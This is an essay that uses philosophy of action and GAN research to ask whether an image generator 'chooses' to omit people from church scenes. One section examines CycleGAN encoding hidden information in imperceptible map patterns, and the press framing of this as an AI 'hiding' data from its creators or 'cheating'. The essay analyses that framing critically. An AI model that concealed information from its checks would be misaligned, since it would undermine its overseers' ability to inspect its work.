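The photographs with people in them still influence the generator indirectly, through the discriminator. For example, the empty churches score 0.47 instead of 0.5, which is a faint sign that there are too many of them. But the correction depends on the slope of the score rather than its level. If all empty churches score 0.47, the slope is zero and the gradient gives the generator no direction to move in. To lead the generator to people, the score would have to rise step by step along a path from an empty churchyard to an occupied one. That path probably runs through half-formed figures, which a competent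 discriminator gives low scores.

Goodfellow adds that each latent vector gets its score independently of the others. In the basic design, then, no score reflects the absence of people from the whole batch. He recommends a modification called minibatch features, which lets the discriminator compare an image with others in its batch.

Che, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*, give much the same diagnosis. The generator rarely produces anything near a missing mode, so it gets very few examples to improve from there. They added a term to the loss, averaged over the photographs. An encoder turns each photograph into a latent vector, the generator turns that vector back into an image, and the loss rises if the image is unlike the photograph or gets a low score from the discriminator. A photograph of a wedding party then affects the generator's training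 even if the generator has never produced a person. On a test set with 1,000 kinds of image, this change substantially reduced the number of missing kinds.

Maximum likelihood, the older way to train generative models, penalizes a generator for leaving out training photographs. Its loss is the sum of $-\log p_G(x)$ over every training photograph $x$, and that term grows without limit as the generator's probability for any one of them approaches zero. Li and Malik write that mode dropping is "effectively disallowed".

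### How training gets stuck

Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, analyse a case small enough to do by hand. There are two training images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the generator makes two images. Training should lower the loss, which, with the best possible discriminator, takes these values:

| Where the two generated images are | Original GAN loss | Pairing loss |
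|---|---|---|
| One on $x_1$, one on $x_2$ | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Both on $x_1$ | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| One on $x_1$, one on neither | −0.347 | −0.347 |

Suppose both generated images have landed on $x_1$. To reach the perfect match in the top row, one of them has to move to $x_2$, but under the original loss, the loss rises from −0.477 to −0.347 as soon as the move begins. Training lowers the loss in small steps, so both images stay at $x_1$. They would be just as stuck if both had landed on $x_2$. Where the images start helps determine which point they get stuck on, and what the pictures show has no effect.

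Sun and colleagues prove that with $n$ different training images there are $n^n - n!$ traps of this kind. That is 2 traps for two images, 21 for three and almost ten billion for ten. The proof assumes that generated images can move freely and that the discriminator can be any continuous function, so the numbers don't apply directly to a real GAN. Sun and colleagues do extend the analysis to neural networks under further assumptions.

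The last column of the table shows how the pairing loss avoids the trap. This loss scores each generated image relative to a photograph instead of on its own, so a generated image can leave $x_1$ without raising the loss. Sun and colleagues prove that the pairing loss has no such traps for any number of images. Huang and colleagues explain that with the original loss, a single boundary may separate all the photographs from all the generated images, and the generated images only have to move just past it, wherever that is easiest. Pairing instead keeps a boundary near every photograph.

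In Huang and colleagues' test, changing the loss to use pairing brought back the 307 missing kinds of image and cut the reverse KL from 0.927 to 0.078. The first GAN's output was also very uneven, since its reverse KL would have been only 0.367 if it had made its 693 kinds equally often. Only the formula for the loss differed between the two runs. The images were of handwritten digits, not people, but it is hard to find a clearer demonstration that an omission can come from the training loss.

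Unstable training can also cause a generator to leave things out. Goodfellow explains this by the order of the two adjustments in $\min_G \max_D V$. If the generator adjusts fully to a fixed discriminator, its best response is to turn every latent vector into the one image with the highest score. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, the generator moves to another, and the cycle repeats. In a toy experiment with several clusters of points, a GAN produced one cluster at a time and cycled among them without ever covering them all. Which clusters it left out would therefore have depended on when training stopped.

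### What a discriminator can fail to notice

The discriminator can also be too weak to detect what the generator leaves out. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove that a discriminator with $p$ adjustable weights can't distinguish, by more than a margin $\varepsilon$, between the full distribution of real images and a collection of only about $p/\varepsilon^2$ of them (leaving out constants and logarithms). Training the discriminator on more images doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size. Training can therefore end with every score close to 0.5, as if the generator had learned the data, even though its output has far less variety.

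Applied to the churches, the theorem shows that a lack of variety can go unnoticed. It doesn't show that one class of object will vanish, though it is sometimes read that way. The StyleGAN2 discriminator that Huang and colleagues used has about 24 million weights, so with a margin of 0.1, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 2.4 billion images, which is a large collection. The impostor in the proof is also a random sample of real images, so about 10% of it would have people in it. For people to vanish, the discriminator would have to be poor at detecting them in particular. It does get only a weak signal, because if type B makes up a tenth of the photographs, leaving it out can change the discriminator's average score by at most 0.1.

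*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) gives a more optimistic view of real discriminators, arguing that those in several GANs already in use were rich enough to tell distributions apart and small enough to learn from a limited number of examples. Even so, a small measured distance can mean either that the generator is close to the data or that the discriminator is too weak to detect the difference, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

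### Li and Malik's warnings, and later work

Li and Malik think mode dropping may have several causes at once, including weak discriminators and the reverse KL. But they warn that the results about divergences don't account for the difference between the true distribution of images and a finite training set. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between any continuous generator and the isolated points of a training set is always 0.693, the maximum, however good or bad the generator's images are. The reverse KL is infinite or undefined if the generator can make an image that isn't in the training set. The figures of 0.105 and 0.036 are correct for two broad types of church, but comparing actual images pixel by pixel would not produce them.

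The best possible discriminator is also a problem. Because a generator takes far fewer random numbers than a picture has colour values, its images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all pictures. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that, under conditions they expect to hold in practice, there is a discriminator that separates such a sheet perfectly from the real images and has a slope of zero almost everywhere. They also trained an early GAN for 25 passes through its data, until its samples were remarkably good, then froze it and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator quickly became almost perfect, in some runs within 50 steps. In practice, engineers therefore train with a discriminator well short of the best, which makes the reverse-KL formula at most a rough guide to which errors the loss tolerates.

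Li and Malik also complained that nobody had a reliable way to measure recall, meaning how much of the data's variety a generator covers. Researchers judged GANs mainly by how good the samples looked, and a generator can do well on that by making only a few kinds of picture well. Measurement has improved since. Ravuri, Rey and colleagues (2023) introduced a test that identifies which modes are missing, in *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods*. They tried it on mock generators, made by deleting up to eight of the ten classes from a standard image collection. It identified the missing classes better than two existing measures, one of which, a popular recall score, substantially overestimated how much of the missing classes was present. But in *CADMA* (2026), researchers gradually moved samples out of six of seven clusters and into the seventh, and several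 existing recall scores were still high when the six were badly depleted.

Training has improved too. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026) report in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* that stabilising techniques have substantially reduced mode dropping, but that variety within a mode can still collapse. A church generator with this fault would include people, but always the same few. In one test the data formed a ring, and a GAN with a common stabiliser had a high recall of 0.948 but a coverage of only 0.372, because its samples bunched on parts of the ring. Lin and colleagues found similar bunching in toy tests of the design by Huang and colleagues.

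Small or unbalanced collections of photographs make the problem worse, as De Mitri and colleagues note. It also occurs outside GANs. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) reports mode collapse in continuous normalising flows, which carry random noise smoothly towards the data and need no discriminator. The theory is also still incomplete. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) says that how mode collapse comes about in practice "remains a mystery", and offers two toy mechanisms, one of which is the numerical error that builds up when training takes steps of finite size.

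A causal explanation of the omissions doesn't by itself rule out a choice. A neuroscientist might explain a painter's decision in terms of neurons, and the painter would still have decided. But we have other grounds for saying that the painter decided, and the omissions alone are not grounds for saying that the generator did. They change with the network's design and loss function, and they include ottomans as readily as people.

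## What a deliberate choice requires

The painter who leaves the beggars out of a street scene could put them in, thinks about it, and leaves them out because of something that comes up in the thinking, perhaps that the buyer dislikes beggars. A critic who says that the church sentence is false can turn this description into an argument:

1. Anything that makes a deliberate choice represents at least two alternatives as alternatives.
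2. It evaluates them.
3. What it does depends on the evaluation.
4. It acts under some aim, such as pleasing a buyer.
5. A trained generator, which only computes $x = G(z)$, does none of these things.

Therefore, the generator doesn't choose to leave people out. This follows if even one of the first four conditions is necessary and the generator fails it, so the critic can have some doubts about the others.

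### Reasons, causes and plans

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" also answers a "Why?", but it gives only a cause. The question doesn't apply in Anscombe's sense if the person acted involuntarily or didn't know that they were doing it. "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer, though Anscombe adds that intentional action would not exist if nobody ever had any other answer.

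If we ask why a generated church has nobody in front of it, the answers concern the latent vector, the weights, the loss and the photographs. They resemble the answer about being startled. Anscombe contrasts "The stove is burning" with "The man is paying his gas bill", where there seems to be much more to the doing, and the generator is like the stove. Anscombe also writes about intention in animals, so the generator's inability to speak isn't the problem. A dog can't tell us why it scratches at a door, but we can answer for it if it runs out as soon as the door opens and never scratches when the door is already open.

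Anscombe also describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, explains that if the basket doesn't match the list, the shopper changes the basket, while the detective changes his list. The shopper's list sets a standard for what he does. If the generator had a standard of leaving people out, an image with people in it would be a mistake, like butter in the basket of a shopper who had decided not to buy any. But Bau and colleagues found too few people in the church images, but still some. When people do appear, the generator has no way to remove them, and in training a good discriminator would even have given the image a high score.

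A person can also have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. A painter who leaves out figures might be bored with painting them and also have a buyer who wants none, but act on only one of these reasons. In a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) argues that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers had been convinced that reasons couldn't cause anything, and Davidson did the most to make the opposite view dominant.

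Davidson's "primary reason" consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The attitude needn't be sensible. Davidson allows for a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it would be worth doing. Davidson also counts intentional omissions as actions, so the account covers leaving things out. On this account, the church sentence is true only if something in the generator amounts to favouring empty scenes and believing that this scene will be empty, and the two together cause the image.

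Anscombe denied that an intention causes the action done in carrying it out, so the critic can't assume that everybody accepts Davidson's version. Their disagreement makes little difference in the generator's case, though. If Davidson is right, we should look for attitudes and beliefs among the causes of an image, or, if Anscombe is, for a pattern of reasons that makes sense of it. The church images don't give us grounds for thinking we would find either.

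In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1992) starts from plans, using the example of someone who intends to fly home on Sunday evening. The traveller must then decide how to get to the airport. The afternoon limousine won't do, because the traveller has already planned to meet a friend then. A taxi and a bus are still possible, so the traveller can weigh speed and convenience against cost. The plan therefore raises some questions and rules out some answers before any weighing begins. Plans are also resistant to reconsideration, because rethinking them takes time and may upset other plans.

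This account covers the painter who resolves at twenty never to paint people again. The policy rules out commissions for weddings, leaves the painter to work out how to fill an empty churchyard, and can stand for years without further thought, though a large enough commission might lead the painter to reconsider it. The generator's weights are more rigid than any policy, but they don't resist reconsideration, because nothing in the system could reconsider. The generator also has no deliberation to save by planning ahead, because it does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every image. Bratman doesn't limit his account to humans, and the same paper ends with a conjecture about how AI researchers should design a planner with limited resources.

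### Choices that don't fit the premises

Some human choices don't fit the four conditions well. People wave to a friend without planning to, and buy their usual coffee without considering the tea. A shopper facing two identical tins of soup takes one without judging it better. A smoker decides it would be best to quit, then lights another cigarette. All of these people act intentionally, and we would normally say that the shopper and the smoker chose.

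The tins and the cigarette count against the third premise if it means that people always do what they judge best, so the critic should use a weaker version. The shopper narrowed the shelf down to two tins by evaluating the options, though evaluation didn't settle which of the two to take. The smoker acted on a real attraction to smoking, and Davidson explains such cases by saying that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the person thinks best. The premises also shouldn't require an inner monologue. Anscombe thought it absurd to set out practical reasoning in full as if it described what goes on in someone's mind. In Anscombe's view, it describes an order among a person's actions and the ends those actions serve.

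By contrast, someone who waves idly or buys their usual coffee may not have represented any alternatives. Someone defending the church sentence might therefore drop the word "deliberate" and say that the generator chooses in the casual way that people choose their coffee. This mostly avoids the first three premises, but not the fourth. Davidson points out that when people say they did something "for no reason", they usually mean they had no reason beyond wanting to do it, so even someone who waves idly wants to wave.

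The loss is part of the training program, and the finished generator neither contains nor computes it. If an engineer deleted the code that defines the loss, the generator would still produce the same images of churches. This counts against the obvious candidate for the generator's aim, which is a low loss.

An omission can be intentional even if it is only a side effect of pursuing another aim. Anscombe imagines a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that the water is poisoned, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention holds that such a man poisons the household intentionally even though he doesn't intend their deaths. In the same way, a painter who leaves out the crowd to finish by noon, knowing that the square will look deserted, omits it intentionally. But the man at the pump still had an aim,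 to do his job, and he knew about the poison.

Having the right attitude, and having it cause the right result, isn't always enough for acting intentionally. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, someone intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and the intention makes them so nervous that they shake. Their intention caused the shaking, but they didn't shake intentionally. Philosophers don't agree on what is missing. The critic of the church sentence doesn't have to solve this problem, because the argument depends only on what is necessary for intentional action, not on what is sufficient.

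### Determinism proves nothing

Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fixed it, so they would not conclude that the generator can't choose just because the same $z$ always gives the same image. Their view is common. Davidson, for example, treats the freedom to act as a causal power. If determinism ruled out choice, it might rule out human choice too. Adding randomness wouldn't help the generator choose, since it would only make the output unpredictable, like the roll of a die.

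We also can't tell from the form of the equation whether a generator makes deliberate choices. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent's decision rule as a deterministic function of the information available to the agent and a source of randomness. A generator is also a deterministic function of a random input, so whether it chooses depends on what happens between the input and the output.

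Could a generator compare two pictures internally, in a single pass, and output the better one? The arithmetic is certainly no obstacle. Many networks are built from units that compute $\max(0, u)$, and

$$\max(a, b) = b + \max(0, \, a - b),$$

so one such unit is enough to find the larger of two numbers. Networks of this kind are full of comparisons. But a comparison of numbers is an evaluation of alternatives only if the numbers stand for how good the alternatives are.

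Good evidence would come from inside the generator. Researchers would need to find, partway through a single pass, one set of numbers that represented the scene with people, another that represented the scene without them, and a quantity that ranked the two. They would then need to change the ranking while leaving both candidates alone. If the output switched to the other scene for many latent vectors, that would support the first three premises. Finding that one $z$ gives people and another doesn't is not support, because any function that isn't constant gives different outputs for some inputs.

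Layer inversion suggested that the church generator couldn't draw large human figures, but that doesn't settle whether it chose to leave them out. A painter who is bad at figures can still consider including some and decide against it. This requires some representation of the option, which the generator would need too. Bau and colleagues' results show no sign of one, and GAN training doesn't require one. The claim that the generator fails the first three conditions is therefore empirical and well supported. A future experiment could show otherwise for some other generator, but that generator would still need an aim to make a deliberate choice.

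### Being selected is not choosing

A defender of the church sentence seems to have a better argument in training, which continually scores images and changes the weights in whichever direction raises the scores. Some sets of weights are kept and others aren't, which is arguably a form of comparing and selecting.

Training is, loosely speaking, a kind of selection, but the generator doesn't do the selecting. Similarly, when a breeder mates certain dogs to get dachshunds with shorter legs, the breeder makes the choice, not the dachshunds. Gradient descent is even less like choice than breeding is, because it doesn't compare candidate generators. It computes a slope at the current weights and adjusts them slightly.

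Kenton and colleagues help make the question more exact by defining agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit does count as one, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

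Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it was heading only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and heading left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenters now put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures change places. A mouse that learns of the change heads left, and this is the evidence that it was heading right *for the cheese*.

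A thermostat fails the same test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. By their definition, the training process is an agent, but the frozen system it produces generally isn't.

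Engineers could run a similar test on the church generator by inserting a step that turns every generated image into a photographic negative before anything else happens to it. The finished generator would keep making ordinary churches, so the final images would be negatives. If the engineers repeated the training with the step just before the discriminator, the corrections would push the new generator towards making negatives, which the step would turn back into ordinary-looking churches. The training process therefore passes the test, but the finished generator does not.

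The church generator can't respond to the effects of its images, partly because its weights are frozen but also because it has no input for information about those effects. A chess program that takes the rules as input and searches for a good move can play differently when given new rules, even though its code is fixed.

If the training process is an agent in this sense, we might ask whether *it* chose to leave people out. Kenton and colleagues' method helps here too, because it separates what a system adapts for from what merely serves that end. They cut the link between the two and see whether the system still responds. Suppose the engineers mask the part of every image where people would stand, so that the discriminator's scores no longer depend on whether anyone is there. No correction would then push the number of people up or down. Training therefore adapts for the score, because if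 it aimed at empty churches for their own sake, it would go on pushing people out.

When a generator produces too few people, it also falls short of the standard it is trained to meet, which is no more a choice than an archer's missing the target.

Kenton and colleagues stress that, under this definition, what counts as a decision depends on which variables the researcher puts in the model. They analyzed a reinforcement learning method in which an "actor" network picks actions and a "critic" network predicts their reward, and they found two agents in a detailed model of the system but one in a coarser model. A GAN in training has a similar structure, so Cohen and Giryes's remark that "the system has two agents" may be defensible as a description of training. But an agent in this sense doesn't have to represent alternatives or have reasons it could give. The engineers, who are part of the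 creation process and certainly make choices, may also do some of the adapting.

### Where people choose

The engineers' most obvious choice is the data. If an engineer deletes every church photograph with a person in it because the client wants empty churches, all four conditions hold, and "The engineer chose to leave people out" is true.

Another choice comes after training. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, describe a "truncation trick". They trained a generator on random numbers from a normal distribution. When making pictures, they left the generator unchanged but redrew any number whose size exceeded a threshold. This made individual pictures better and the collection less varied. They show samples at thresholds from 2 down to 0.04, and at 0.04 the samples of each kind of object look nearly alike.

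Even a mild threshold affects most images. About 95.4% of the numbers from a normal distribution lie between −2 and 2. The chance that all 64 numbers in a latent vector fall in that range is $0.954^{64}$, or about 5%, so a threshold of 2 would alter roughly 95% of the vectors.

StyleGAN uses a different version. It first turns the latent vector $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$, and the operator then pulls $w$ towards its average, $\bar{w}$. *TopP&R* (2023) gives the formula:

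$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

When $\psi$ is 1, the vectors do not change, and when $\psi$ is 0, every image comes from the same average vector. *Exploring and Exploiting Hubness Priors for High-Quality GAN Latent Sampling* (2022) gives 0.7 as the recommended setting, which moves every vector 30% of the way to the average. It notes that this setting misses some of the vectors that the paper's sampling method selects.

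Suppose a generator draws people only when one number in $w'$ is more than 1.5 standard deviations above average. With no truncation, that happens in 6.7% of images. With $\psi$ at 0.7, the number before truncation has to be more than $1.5/0.7$, or 2.14, standard deviations above average, which happens in only 1.6% of images. By changing one setting, the operator has removed people from about three-quarters of the images that would have had them. Real generators are unlikely to be this simple.

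Whether the operator chose to leave people out depends on what the operator knew. In one of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch to light up a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. His one action was intentional under the description "turning on the light" but unintentional under the description "alerting the prowler". Similarly, an operator who set $\psi$ to 0.7 to get better pictures, and never noticed that the people had gone, chose the setting but not the omission. Asked "Why did you leave people out?", this operator could truthfully reply, "I didn't know I was doing that." Anscombe counts this among the answers that show the question doesn't apply. An operator who noticed and carried on is more like Anscombe's man at the pump.

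Operators can combine these methods. *Instance Selection for GANs* (2020) selected the training images and then truncated the latent vectors after training, and the pictures looked better than with either method alone. Somebody may then generate a hundred churches, compare them and pick one for a book cover. If the cover shows an empty churchyard, "chose" is the right word, because that person saw the alternatives and picked one for a purpose.

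### The map that contained a photograph

The best case for attributing intent to a GAN comes from an experiment with CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of image without needing matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography is the practice of concealing one message inside another.)

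CycleGAN has two generators. One, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and the other, $G$, turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Each kind of image has its own discriminator, and the training program also adds a cycle-consistency loss:

$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert + \lVert F(G(y)) - y \rVert$$

The first term is large if a photograph changes when it is turned into a map and back. The second term works the same way for maps. Researchers hope that the map's visible features, such as roads and buildings, will carry the information about the photograph.

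Chu and colleagues gave the trained system an aerial photograph that wasn't in its training data. The photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. On the generated map, the roof was a plain grey area, but the reconstructed photograph had all the dots in the right places. The same happened with nearly every photograph they tried. When they boosted the map's local contrast, the seemingly blank areas showed a faint, fine texture that a real map didn't have.

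To find out where the information was, they added random noise to the maps and measured how much the reconstructions changed, averaging over 50 photographs. Noise of 3 brightness steps out of 256, too little for anyone to see, did close to the maximum damage. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. But noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel did hardly any harm. Most of the information about the photograph must therefore have been in the faint, fine pattern rather than in what we would call the map.

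They also edited a tree onto a grass field in two different places, recorded how each tree changed the map, and added both changes to the original map. The reconstruction had both trees. This is strong evidence of an encoding rather than an accident of a few pictures, but it leaves open what else the result is evidence of.

A small calculation shows why training would favour such an encoding. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, because maps don't show trees or the colours of roofs. Suppose that a certain pixel is black (0) in half of the photographs that share a map and white (1) in the other half. If the map is exactly the same in both cases, $G$ has to give the same answer, $r$, for both. The error is $r$ for the black pixels and $1 - r$ for the white ones, so the average error is

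$$\tfrac{1}{2}r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever $r$ is. But if $F$ makes one spot on the map brighter by 3/256 when the pixel is white, $G$ can multiply this difference by about 85 and bring the error down to zero. Noise of around 3/256 will then ruin the reconstruction, because $G$ multiplies the noise as well.

Training can reach this arrangement gradually. Maps from an imperfect $F$ will vary slightly with the photograph, and any change that makes $G$ more sensitive to useful variation lowers the loss. Chu and colleagues found that, as training continued, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make $G$ produce a given photograph, which fits this explanation. The discriminator limits how visible the pattern can become, since it would give an obviously speckled map a low score.

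Chu and colleagues put "hides" in quotation marks when they first apply it to CycleGAN, and they also put "cheat" in quotation marks, but they later use "hiding" without them. Headline writers covering the experiment went further and described the AI as hiding data from its creators.

"Hid" is reasonable in one sense. Training with a discriminator favours patterns that the discriminator can't detect, so the pattern wasn't faint by luck. A moth's wings hide it from birds for a similar reason, and people say so without supposing that the moth planned anything. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that the network tried to stop someone from finding the information, least of all a human being. The loss didn't depend on what people can see, and we miss the pattern because it is faint.

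"Cheated" is worse, because cheating requires a rule. The engineers hoped that the visible content of the map would carry the information, but the loss included only the reconstruction error and the discriminators' scores, and a map with a faint pattern does well on both. CycleGAN broke no rule in its training. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) also use "cheat" in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, but they write that the loss "forces" the generator to hide information. It's hard to see how both words could be literally right, since a student forced to copy is hardly cheating.

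"Forces" is also slightly too strong. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to turn videos of one computer-generated actor into videos of another. Each image had a single correct counterpart and the translation didn't need to discard any information, but they still found the encoding. In that case, the loss seems to have allowed the encoding without requiring it.

Their main experiment is close to a real version of Kenton and colleagues' test. During training, they added noise to each translated image before the second generator received it, so that a faint pattern would no longer help the reconstruction. A training process that adapts should then rely less on such patterns, and this one did. On frames from a video game, their measure of how badly noise disrupts the reconstruction fell from 447 to 94. On aerial photographs, it fell only from 251 to 222, but another measure gave a clearer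 result. They replaced each colour on a generated map with the nearest colour used in real maps, which wipes out faint patterns, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. With noise in training, that figure fell from 21.8 to 12.3.

All of this adaptation happened during training. A spy who learned that the censor was smudging all the letters would write larger or find another route. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction, but the trained $F$ would still have produced exactly the same map if given the same photograph again.

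## What it would take for a generator to know what it avoids

A painter who has given up painting people knows what he no longer paints. If the church generator avoids people in anything like the same way, it should know something too. Researchers do discuss what GANs know, and *On the Units of GANs* (2019), the record of an invited talk, includes the question "What does a GAN know?" In their study of the church generator, Bau and colleagues ask whether there are objects that a GAN "decides not to learn about". Taken literally, that phrase undermines itself, since anyone who decides not to learn about people must already know something about them.

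"The GAN knows" can mean at least four things:

- Its weights carry information about churches.
- It has a skill, drawing churches.
- Something in it represents a fact, such as that doors belong in walls.
- Something in it represents the thing it leaves out.

The generator does carry information about its training photographs, but that isn't enough for it to know anything about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* entry mentions that a tree's rings are evidence of its age, and nobody concludes that the tree knows how old it is. The generator's weights carry information about the photographs because different photographs would have produced different weights. They also carry information about the missing people, but someone else has to extract it by running the generator 10,000 times and counting the people in its images.

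### Knowing how to draw a church

Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. In the introduction to his book, he describes people who know their way around their own parish but can't draw or read a map of it. Perhaps the generator knows how to draw churches in this way, without knowing any facts about them.

Ryle also argued that intelligent action need not start with thinking about a rule or a fact. Thinking about a rule is itself something we can do well or badly, and if doing it intelligently required thinking about another rule first, nobody could ever begin. So the fact that the generator never consults a rule about doors doesn't show that it knows nothing about them. People mostly don't consult one either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Carl Ginet's example of someone who leaves a room by automatically turning the knob and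 pushing. This person knows that the door opens that way but needn't put it into words.

A better objection is that skill takes more than good results. A clumsy person and a clown may both tumble, but only the clown does it on purpose, using knowledge of how to tumble. Ryle thought that skilled performers also regulate what they do and are ready to correct their slips, whereas a clock keeps good time without doing either. The trained generator is more like the clock, because nothing in it checks the finished picture for mistakes such as a steeple that joins the roof at an impossible angle.

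Some philosophers, including Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, reject Ryle's distinction and hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On a simple version of their view, people who know how to swim know that some way of moving is a way to swim. But a beginner can learn this fact by watching a swimmer and still sink. A common reply is that the beginner doesn't grasp the fact in the practical way that knowing how to swim requires. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the generator has to know some facts to know how to draw churches, which makes the skill harder to establish, whereas on Ryle's view it could have the skill without knowing any facts. So we can't infer from well-drawn churches that the generator knows people are missing from them.

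### Units for trees and doors

The best evidence that a generator contains more than patterns of pixels comes from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*. They examined Progressive GANs trained on churches, kitchens, conference rooms and other scenes. Most of their results concern a layer with 512 units. For each image, a unit produces a small grid of numbers, which works like a coarse map of the picture. The researchers enlarged the grid to the size of the picture, marked the pixels where its numbers were above a threshold, and compared them with the pixels that a segmentation network had labelled as, say, "table":

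$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{average area that both mark}}{\text{average area that either marks}}$$

If the unit and the segmentation network each mark 100 pixels and 50 of those pixels overlap, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables varied in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas. A conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies.

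These matches are rough, and the researchers counted any score above 0.05 as a confident label. To check the labels, they showed people the image patches that activated each living-room unit most strongly and asked for a word or two. At least half of the answers agreed for 201 of the 512 units. The automatic method had confidently labelled 154 of those 201, and raters judged 149 of the labels accurate. The labels are evidently good where they exist, but people did not agree on a name for about 60% of the units.

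A unit might go with trees without causing them, so the researchers also switched units on and off. Let $r_U$ be the numbers from the chosen units, $r_{\text{rest}}$ the other numbers in the layer, and $G_f$ the later layers, which turn both into an image:

$$x = G_f(r_U, r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_{\text{off}} = G_f(0, r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_{\text{on}} = G_f(k, r_{\text{rest}})$$

Here $k$ is a fixed setting for each kind of object. The causal effect of the units is the average amount of the object in $x_{\text{on}}$ minus the average amount in $x_{\text{off}}$. An optimiser searched for the units with the largest effect.

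In the conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 erased most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs got smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. In the churches, switching off tree units removed trees and left the buildings standing. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) adds that walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The later layers computed these once the tree signal was gone, and there had never been anything behind the trees for the generator to know about.

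The researchers also tried to add doors to the church scenes. They set 20 door units to the same values at one location after another. This produced a door on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and the door's size, angle and style suited the wall. It produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

These results show that the generator has internal variables that correspond to kinds of object, that these variables help cause the objects to appear, and that their effects depend on the surroundings. They don't show that the generator believes anything about doors or is aware of a rule. Bau and colleagues found that windows were hard to remove from bedrooms, noted that building codes require bedrooms to have them, and wrote that the GAN "seems to have caught on to that pattern". But the same photographs would have trained the same generator even if they came from a country without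 building codes. The generator may not even have caught on to the pattern, since windows may be hard to remove just because more than 20 units help to draw them.

They also suggest that later layers can "veto" a door in the wrong place. But the later layers may simply never have learned to respond to a door signal in the middle of the sky, because that combination hardly ever came up in training. In that case, the door would be missing without anything having blocked it. The researchers leave open how the door signal disappears.

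### A representation has to be able to be wrong

Whether a tree unit represents trees depends on what representation requires. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, who developed influential theories of representation in the 1980s, both insisted that a representation can be wrong. Smoke is a sign of fire, but it can't misrepresent fire. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty is wrong because its function is to show how much fuel there is. For Dretske, roughly, a state represents something if it has the function of indicating that thing. In animals, evolution or learning can supply the function.

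On Millikan's theory, what the state means depends on how other things use it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover. Taking cover helps them only if there is danger, so the slap means danger, and a slap set off by a harmless falling branch is a false alarm.

Dretske's theory is awkward to apply to a tree unit. A gauge responds to fuel already in the tank, but the tree appears in the image only after the unit has been active, and partly because of it. Millikan's theory fits better. The later layers use the unit's numbers, and training kept weights that helped to produce high-scoring images, which is arguably enough to give the unit a function. Its activity would then be more like an instruction to put a tree in a certain place than a report that a tree is there. A door signal that produces no door in the sky would likewise be an unfulfilled instruction, not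 a false report.

Some units also cause visible flaws. Bau and colleagues found 20 of them by looking through image samples by hand. Switching them off reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. People judged the repaired image more realistic 72.4% of the time. Switching off 20 random units made no difference.

It is reasonable to argue that the generator represents trees the way a recipe represents butter. But that is much less than knowing that something is true, which normally requires a well-founded belief.

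### Looking for the missing people

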